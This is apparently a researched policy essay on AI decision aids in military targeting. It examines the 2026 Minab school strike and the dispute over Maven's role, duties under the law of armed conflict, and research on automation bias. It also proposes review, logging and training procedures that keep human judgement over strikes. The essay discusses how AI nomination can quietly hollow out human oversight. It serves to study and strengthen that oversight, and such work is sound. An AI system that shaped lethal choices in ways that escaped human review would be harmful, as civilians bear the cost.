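Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the checks that normally apply. The base would have been a deliberate target, one the military selects in advance, on a list that Central Command keeps and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Anyone who saw an anomaly could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Another,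 optional step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command carried it out.

Albergotti points out that reviewers who worked from the old entry had little reason to doubt it, however many times they looked. But an internet search could have turned up independent evidence of the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report that Albergotti cites.

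Time pressure is also a weaker excuse here than on the *Vincennes*. The target was a building, which could not move, and it had probably been on the list for years. The staff could have made the search before the war began, when the delay would have done almost no harm.

### The dispute over AI's part in the Minab strike

Many people blamed AI within days, because Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude, to plan strikes. But in the first reports, according to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the *Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and suggested human error. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the people who had gathered the intelligence and built the target list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the human-led process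 did.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The second killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. The comparison shows that American forces could make terrible targeting errors without Maven, but it cannot show that Maven made no difference in 2026.

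In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, based on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Some headlines claimed much more. Erfan's said the Pentagon blamed AI, and the title of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's software, although the article's summary lists over-reliance on Maven as one of several contributing factors.

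Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an Outlook India article from September 2026. In a television interview in October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that AI was not picking the targets and that targeting is a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI.

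Sankar meant this as praise for the software, but it also helps explain how over-reliance could arise. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent about four person-hours on each strike. One person with four hours for 1,000 strikes has about 14 seconds for each. Verifying intelligence is not the planners' job, and other staff may still spend longer on it. Still, somebody might happen to look up the site during four hours of work on a target, which nobody will do in 14 seconds.

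The accounts from March and September are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. People made the false entry and failed to correct it, years before the war, but a staff could still rely too much on Maven. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis which says that Maven took over the wrong classification and fed it into the targeting process without verification. A planner who sees an old entry on a modern map, with a munition already matched to it, may assume that someone has checked it recently. The planner would then be trusting the whole chain of people and databases behind the screen too much, and the software would make this easier by hiding how old the entry was.

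The Bloomberg account deserves more weight than the early denials because it came later and its sources had taken part in the review, but it does not establish how much AI contributed. That depends on what the planners saw on the screen, whether it included the date of the intelligence, and whether they skipped a check because they believed the system had done it. The sources also have their own interests. Palantir has a product to defend, and officials may prefer to blame a machine or a junior analyst. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, though he might have been expected to defend the technology or blame the database.

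The mistake at Minab was about who used the building. The military already knew that there was a building at those coordinates, and a perfect detector would have confirmed it. Maven's low accuracy in identifying objects is an argument against the system, but it isn't relevant to this case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Those figures matter when the task is to find something like a tank under trees.

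Speed made a mistake of this kind more dangerous. If 99.9% of the entries on a target list are right, a force that strikes 1,000 targets should expect one of them to be wrong. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. At the same rate, 13 of those 13,000 would be wrong. A slower campaign has the same share of wrong entries, but the staff may discover the first mistake before they reach the others. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that armed forces rarely ask for tools that would help prevent them.

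### What has changed since the strike

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them. Other commanders therefore cannot study the best-documented failure of their own procedures.

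The Pentagon has made changes around the targeting system, but for a different reason. It stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, and Sankar says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others have replaced it. A new language model will not correct an old database entry unless somebody gives it that task and access to the database.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software could compare the target database with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents soon afterwards. The cross-check is a good idea, because a public map is independent of the database and might well have shown the school. But it would risk omission errors. Once reviewers are used to the alerts, they may treat an entry without one as verified, even if the site is a clinic that opened last month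 and is not yet on any map. An enemy could also register a barracks as a school on a public map.

### Why hindsight makes these cases look simpler

In three of the four cases, better information existed but did not reach the person who needed it. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis had the altitude. In the Tornado case, other units had a fuller picture of the airspace, and at Minab, an analyst had written a note. Neither more nor less trust in the machine would have brought this information to the commander. Gaza is the exception if Abraham's sources are right that the people in charge knew about the errors.

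The warnings are also much easier to see now than they were at the time. Anyone who reads about Minab learns of the 2019 note and the school together. A reviewer in February 2026 would have had to find that note among analysts' notes on thousands of sites, many of which recorded a new wall or gate that meant nothing. The warning from the officer on the *Vincennes* who said that the aircraft might be commercial is also easier to recognize in hindsight. If the aircraft had been an F-14, the remark would have been a distraction that nearly led to the loss of the ship.

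The crew had a recent reason to fear that outcome. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired at the aircraft. Someone who studied only the *Stark* would tell captains to shoot sooner, the opposite of the advice they would draw from the *Vincennes* alone.

Investigators also choose cases by their results. They do not hold an inquiry when a Patriot crew trusts its screen and destroys a real missile, or when a reviewer takes a school off a list and nothing happens. A commander therefore cannot learn from four disasters how often machines mislead people, or whether people who check more often do better overall. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, because a force that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools help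 or hurt. To find out, it would need to count its successes and near misses as well as its disasters.

A fairer test of a past decision is what a careful person could have done without knowing the outcome. Rogers had less than four minutes and was hearing the wrong altitude from his crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute and no data link. At Minab, the staff had a fixed target, a list prepared long in advance and a public record of the school. Looking up each site before the war began would have been a reasonable precaution even if every entry on the list had turned out to be right.

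## Legal duties and staff procedures for relying on AI

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a commander acted lawfully depends on what she could have known before an attack, whatever the result. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its main duties bind them as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states.

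### Four duties before an attack

Suppose a decision aid flags a workshop as a factory for attack drones. The duty of distinction allows the commander to attack only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Even if somebody once built drones in the workshop, it is a lawful target only if its use still contributes to military action.

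The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that an attack on the drones would kill six people in the next house, but it cannot measure whether six deaths are excessive, because that depends on how much destroying the drones matters compared with human lives.

The duty of precaution requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that customary law also requires her to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander with an idle drone and a target that cannot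 move must therefore do more checking than a commander whose troops are under fire.

If doubt remains, the protocol requires commanders to presume that a person is a civilian and that a building normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy. States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain applies it only if substantial doubt remains after commanders assess the available information. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, then added one to its Law of War Manual in July 2023.

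A database can reverse this presumption in practice. If an old entry lists the workshop as military, reviewers start from that label and look for a reason to remove it, even though the law requires them to justify an attack.

### What a reasonable commander must know about a model

Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Under its test, an attack was disproportionate if a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

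The standard allows for honest mistakes. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. They were not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by the situation as he had seen it.

A commander cannot learn whether the workshop makes drones by reading a neural network's weights. The law is unlikely to require her to try, just as she is not expected to take apart a missile's fuse before firing it. To make "reasonable use" of information, she probably should ask her staff what they can find out, such as how old the evidence is, where the developers tested the model and how often it has been wrong locally. If nobody can tell her, she needs other evidence to resolve her doubt about the target.

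Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries about a subtler failure, in which the commander asks for a casualty estimate and considers nothing else. Some forces use a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. Suppose the cutoff is five and the software predicts four deaths. A strike on the workshop would not need higher approval, but four deaths could still be excessive if the workshop only repairs drone batteries. The cutoff determines who must approve the strike, and a hurried staff can easily mistake a prediction below it for a finding that the strike is proportionate.

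The standard may also change as the aids become more common. If most commanders accept a certain system's estimates, a court could come to regard accepting them as reasonable. It could equally ask why a commander ignored the system's warning.

### Dorsey and Bo on the targeting cycle

Western forces divide targeting into six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, comparing ways of attacking them, assigning forces, carrying out the strike and assessing the result. Dorsey finds that staffs use AI aids mostly to develop targets, compare weapons and carry out strikes.

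In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the common view that these systems are harmless because a person approves each strike. They argue that a system may already have identified, selected and nominated the target before the person is asked to approve it. Bias, system errors and speed can then weaken the person's oversight.

Their argument is stronger than the general complaint that commanders approve whatever the AI suggests. Suppose the enemy assembles drones at 200 sites and the aid presents 20 of them. The commander can reject any of the 20, but she never sees the other 180, one of which might offer the same military advantage with no houses nearby. When targets offer the same advantage, the protocol requires the attacker to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The commander cannot meet this duty by carefully reviewing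 each nominated target if the safer target was never on the list.

Dorsey and Bo's main case is the reported Israeli use of AI in Gaza, where the facts are in dispute. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says that Israeli procedures confine the systems to gathering intelligence early in the targeting process, and that experts, including legal advisers, then corroborate the facts and check the attack's legality. If staff follow them, these procedures address much of the worry about wrong nominations, but not the worry about the 180 missing sites, because the lawyers also see only what reaches them.

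### Whether refusing an accurate aid can be unlawful

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges the argument that decision aids could help forces comply with the law and spare civilians through faster and wider analysis. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, Wen Zhou and Anna Greipl state its position that aids can inform the decisions the law requires of people but should never replace human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

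One objection to a moratorium is that a commander who must take every feasible precaution may breach that duty by not using an available aid that would catch mistakes her analysts miss. Meerveld and colleagues make a broader argument of this kind in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023).

The reply depends on what "more accurate" means. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI shouldn't be compared with error-prone humans, because people and machines produce the result together. Klonowska and Woodcock, whose work is summarised in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation*, argue that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations about AI in real wars.

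An invented example shows how much it matters how staff use an AI aid. Analysts working alone wrongly approve 10 of every 100 civilian buildings they examine, and the aid alone would wrongly approve 5. In one headquarters, the analysts accept the aid's 5 mistakes and add 7 of their own among the other buildings, because they now look less carefully. They wrongly approve 12, more than they did without the aid. In another headquarters, a building is approved only if the analyst and the aid approve it separately. If their mistakes are independent, only one civilian building in 200 is wrongly approved, although the staff will also reject some real targets.

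The duty of precaution gives a commander good reason to use an AI aid as an extra way to stop a strike, and might require her to do so, provided that the aid works in her theatre. It gives her no good reason to strike because the aid recommends it, and it is much harder to see how it could require her to.

### What policy requires in late 2026

Policies say more than treaties about automation bias, but few of them bind anyone and some do not cover decision aids at all.

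The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. Under provision G, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand a system's limits, judge its use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This covers commanders who approve strikes as well as operators. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so compliance with provision G depends on each government's willingness to follow it.

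A UN group of governmental experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2025 version includes a request that states counter automation bias among users. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows that the text was still a draft on 1 September 2026. Even if states adopted it, it would have little effect on decision aids, because the group defines its subject as systems that engage a target without human intervention.

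The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, has a similar limit. It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is unclear whether that requirement still applies. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo from January 2026 apparently removed it. In June, however, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an appeal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to the armed services committees of Congress, still cited the directive as current policy. The memo may have changed the department's priorities without changing the directive's text. A commander who slows down cannot count on the phrase to protect her.

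Congress could close part of the gap. Hudson reports that a House committee's defence bill would extend Pentagon AI policy to software that materially influences planning, target development or recommendations to attack. Senators introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June. Neither proposal gives commanders any duty or protection unless it becomes law.

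Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is the most useful of these documents for a staff. It applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises, and it makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical risks. It is internal policy, so the ministry would deal with a breach before any court did.

### Five procedures and the evidence for them

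None of these documents includes instructions for what a staff should do when the workshop appears on the screen. Five procedures could help, though researchers have tested most of them on students or medical workers and hardly any on targeting staffs.

**Recording one's own judgement.** The analyst examines the images and writes down what she thinks the building is, how sure she is and what would change her mind before she sees the machine's flag. The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, which may be one reason they seldom followed it when it was wrong. The experiment can't show whether answering first helped, because it had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

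*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) did make such comparisons, with people who used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before they accepted the advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found a drawback among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who committed to an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first therefore protects bad judgements as well as good ones. It is better suited to decisions about strikes, where wrongly acting is usually the worse mistake, than to a search for incoming missiles.

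Shortly before the attack, a second analyst checks whether the workshop is still a military objective. She should not see the first analyst's conclusion, and she should look for evidence that the aid has not used. Wolf distinguishes seeking such evidence from looking again at the system's data. She could learn more from a telephone call to someone who knows the street than from another hour with the same image.

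Adding a second person is not enough to catch an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared students working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. In hospitals, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of nurses double-checking medicines and found too little evidence to say that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Two people who share a screen probably each expect the other to notice a mistake, so the second analyst should work apart from the first.

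**A named officer argues against the strike**, making the best case that the workshop is civilian or that a lawful strike would be a mistake. British practice already divides part of this work between two advisers. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser asks whether it should. Even if a strike is lawful, local people might stop helping the force because of it.

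The evidence on appointed critics is mixed. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, groups found better solutions when a member truly disagreed than when somebody played devil's advocate. An officer who argues against every target soon becomes easy to ignore. The written first judgements show who doubted the target before the machine's answer arrived, so the commander can ask that person to argue against it and appoint a critic only when nobody had doubts.

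Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders. But an order to strike a workshop that may not be a military target is rarely *clearly* unlawful, so this duty gives little protection to a lieutenant who suspects the AI was wrong to flag it. A staff rule could let anyone in the chain of command hold a strike until the commander answers their objection in writing, and could forbid superiors to mention the hold in that person's appraisal.

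The support for this rule is indirect. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital wards found more reported drug errors where nurses had more supportive managers, probably because the nurses felt safer admitting errors. This suggests that people hide problems when they expect blame, though reporting a past error is easier than stopping a colonel's strike. The commander also needs a limit on holds when her troops are under attack. She could keep the power to override a hold immediately, as long as she signs for the decision.

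A log of overrides should record the AI's recommendation, the software version, the age of the evidence, the analyst's first judgement, the final decision and what the staff later learned. It must also include the recommendations that officers accepted. Suppose officers overrode 40 of 400 recommendations and were right 30 times. The commander would learn something about her officers from those overrides, but to learn how good the AI is, she would also have to check a sample of the 360 recommendations they accepted.

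The lack of such records already matters. When the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Logs can help hospitals find problems with automated alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues reported in 2006 that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. A hospital that finds a rate near the top of that range can infer that its alerts are poor, its doctors have stopped reading them, or both.

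A log also makes people answerable, and there is better evidence that this helps. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students on the flight task made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have this benefit. In an earlier study by the same group, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, so a log may have no effect if officers regard it as paperwork.

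### Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day

If a force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it strikes one every 86 seconds. A commander who sets aside two hours for approvals and spends ten minutes per target can examine 12, so other people must decide on the remaining 988.

Suppose the procedures take 34 minutes of staff time for each target: 4 to record a first judgement, 12 for the fresh check, 8 each for the critic and the analyst who answers, and 2 for the log. These timings are invented, and reviewing a large command centre would take far longer than reviewing a lone workshop. If each reviewer can work carefully for ten hours a day, the staff needs the following.

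| Workload | Staff hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in one day | 567 | 57 |
| 340 targets a day | 193 | 20 |
| 1,000 fixed sites, reviewed over 30 days | 19 | 2 |

The middle row is roughly the average rate of the American campaign against Iran. Reviewing targets at that rate would take 20 people doing nothing else, as many as the whole targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Some of the staff that AI frees from finding targets would have to check them instead.

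The last row matters most for the opening day of a war, when many of the targets, like the one at Minab, are buildings already on a list. Two people could put 1,000 of them through the whole procedure in a month. Spending five minutes checking each one for changes just before the strikes would take another 83 hours, or one day's work for nine people. But nobody can review mobile launchers or newly found headquarters in advance.

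Suppose that 20 reviewers face 1,000 new targets. At 34 minutes per target they can finish 353, leaving 647. To finish them all, they would have to cut the time to 12 minutes per target, which the fresh check alone would use up. The staff will be tempted to skip steps when nobody can tell they were skipped. For example, an analyst can fill in her "first" judgement after reading the machine's answer, and nobody could tell from the log.

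### How speed and careers defeat a procedure

Witnesses told a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a targeting staff. The arithmetic makes their warning credible, but the hearing could not establish how long American reviewers spend on a target.

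Adding reviewers would reduce each analyst's workload but would not change the incentives. Suppose one analyst clears 60 targets in a shift, while another clears 40 and stops two strikes on civilian buildings. Their superiors can see both totals that evening. They will learn about the two buildings only if somebody later proves that they were civilian, and nobody is likely to investigate a strike that did not happen. The officials who praise Maven in public also count targets and hours saved. An ambitious officer will notice this, and a formal rule protecting refusal will not help her much if promotion boards reward throughput.

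The accountability experiments suggest changing what superiors measure to include accuracy. Airports test baggage screeners with software that sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon to see whether they catch it. A targeting staff could put known civilian buildings into the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a firing unit, and count how many each reviewer stops. An analyst who clears 40 targets while her colleague clears 60 would then have a record of her accuracy to show her superiors.

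Hudson proposes a stronger remedy, modelled on the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in comparable missions until an independent review was complete. This would give commanders a reason to care about errors before they happen, but a unit that depends on the system would also have a reason not to look for civilian casualties. The people who look for them should therefore not answer to the commander who would lose the system.

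## Practical experience that teaches when to rely on AI

A staff that follows every procedure still has to judge which AI recommendations look wrong. Officers expect to learn this from experience, but experience can also make people more confident without making them better. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) tried to work out when experience improves judgment and when it only increases confidence. They came from opposite camps, since Kahneman had mostly studied experts' mistakes and Klein their successes.

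### Two conditions for sound intuition

They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that there are reliable signs of what is happening, and people must be able to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders' work meets both. Klein and colleagues found that experienced commanders usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

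Kahneman and Klein compare war to poker, which has reliable signs but also a lot of luck. A good decision improves the odds but can still end badly, so an officer needs many cases to learn from. If she uses an AI decision aid, she also has to learn where the aid goes wrong. Some decisions give her a much better chance to learn than others.

| Decision | Reliable signs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a vehicle mark on a training range | Many | Complete, the same day |
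| Send shells to a battery that the aid expects to run short | Many | The battery reports its stocks within days |
| Strike a building on the target list | Some | Shows the damage, but seldom who used the building |
| Refuse to strike that building | Some | Usually none |
| Prepare for an attack that the aid forecasts for next month | Few | Late, and the preparations may have changed the outcome |

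Kahneman and Klein cite a review of many professions by James Shanteau, who found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. An officer could therefore learn to judge vehicle marks well but still judge forecasts poorly. She might not notice the difference, because confidence is a bad guide to where expertise ends. As a young psychologist in the Israeli military, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the officer school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he went on feeling certain.

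Feedback is the harder condition to meet in war. A commander who has refused 30 AI-recommended strikes and heard nothing more may conclude that she is good at spotting the AI's mistakes, but she would also have heard nothing if 25 of the 30 had been real targets.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The physician did not wash between patients, so the check spread the disease and the predictions came true. Similarly, if a headquarters records every man killed in a listed building as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, each strike will seem to confirm the list.

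### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a staff has used an aid in 30 exercises and it has never failed. If the aid fails in a share f of exercises, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

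f ≈ 3/n.

After 30 exercises without a failure, the failure rate could still be about one in ten. It takes about 300 such exercises to rule out a rate above one in 100, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above one in 1,000.

The limit of about 10% for 30 exercises is optimistic because it assumes that the staff would have noticed every failure. If they would have noticed only half, the limit doubles to about 20%. It also assumes that the exercises were independent, but 30 runs of the same script on the same range are closer to one trial than to 30.

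Slides published by the US National Academies give the example of a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time, which a typical user never encounters. If 100 officers each used an aid with this failure rate 30 times, they would see about three failures in total. About 97 of the officers would see none and would honestly report that the aid had always worked. An armed force can learn about rare failures only by pooling its users' records, and the pooled records are useful only if everyone used the same version of the software in similar conditions.

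An update can make a system's track record a poor guide to its reliability. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engines were placed differently on the wing than those of the older 737. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software to make it fly like the older model. Boeing trusted the software partly because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. In two crashes, a faulty sensor reading led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and everyone on board died. The software was not AI, but a commander could easily make the same mistake by trusting an updated detection aid because the previous version was reliable.

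Officers' knowledge of an AI aid's errors can also become outdated when the aid is updated. Suppose a commander has discovered that her aid misreads vehicles under trees, so she always has analysts check those identifications. A new version corrects this error but misreads vehicles beside buildings. She still has the analysts check the vehicles under trees, and she may now be worse at catching errors than an officer who has never used the aid.

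### Practising with an aid that fails

Trainers can cause rare failures instead of waiting for them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures teaches people more than hearing about them. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

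The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. Everyone then worked with it for 100 minutes, during which it handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last one.

When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the students who had only heard the warning had learned from the first. A force that relies on warnings may therefore learn just as well in the end, but its members could first experience a miss during an operation.

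The training had no such effect on commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues that had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid gave no alert. Trainers who want officers to catch both wrong marks and missing ones should therefore include both in training.

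About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it. After an exercise, trainers should therefore ask how an officer interpreted an image as well as whether she opened it.

The groups had only about a dozen people each, so a single student changes a result by eight or nine percentage points. The difference at the first miss is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, used a similar task and varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. It found that failures affected people more strongly than periods when the aid worked, which also supports planting some failures.

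Long experience of the work only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of radiography students by 9.6% and that of qualified radiographers by 4.3%. A colonel with 25 years of service may similarly be harder to mislead than a lieutenant, but she still needs practice with the AI's errors.

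### Whether a warning is enough

Warnings are much cheaper than exercises, and some evidence suggests that they work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task with a biased AI. Participants who were told the AI's error rate in the first experiment, or given a general warning in the second, made fewer errors than those who received no warning. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions. It only made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, when they worked alone.

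The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. This is compatible with the spacecraft experiment if "prevent" means "eliminate", since nearly a fifth of the better-trained students still overlooked the first miss. A commander should expect training that includes automation failures to reduce errors, but should keep the independent checks.

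Recent research on language models suggests that feedback is what teaches people when to rely on them. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy. The researchers expected this adjustment to be harder without feedback, because people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know. For example, an intelligence officer who asks a model about the enemy's intentions doesn't already know the answer.

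*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people created diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. An AI that fails on an easy task may have an unexpected weakness, and people may not infer this without training.

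Practice with examples probably teaches officers to recognize cases where an aid is unreliable better than a list of its known weaknesses would. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why such lists often disappoint, and finds that people have trouble matching a description of a failure to the case in front of them. An officer can easily remember that the aid is unreliable when records are old, but still has to notice that a particular record is old.

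### Patriot crews after 2003

The US Army had a strong reason to improve its training after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

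In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) blames the training more than the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews because it assumed that an automated system needs less skill. Hawley argues that it needs more, because routine work is easy to automate and people are left with the confusing cases. To handle those, an operator must understand how the software reaches its conclusions.

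The content of the training was also a problem. Crews practised rote drills, and the Army judged them ready when they could carry out the steps. These drills teach an operator how to respond when the screen shows an incoming missile, but not to check whether the missile is real. Hawley wanted crews to practise on "tough cases" that would stretch their understanding and teach them when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

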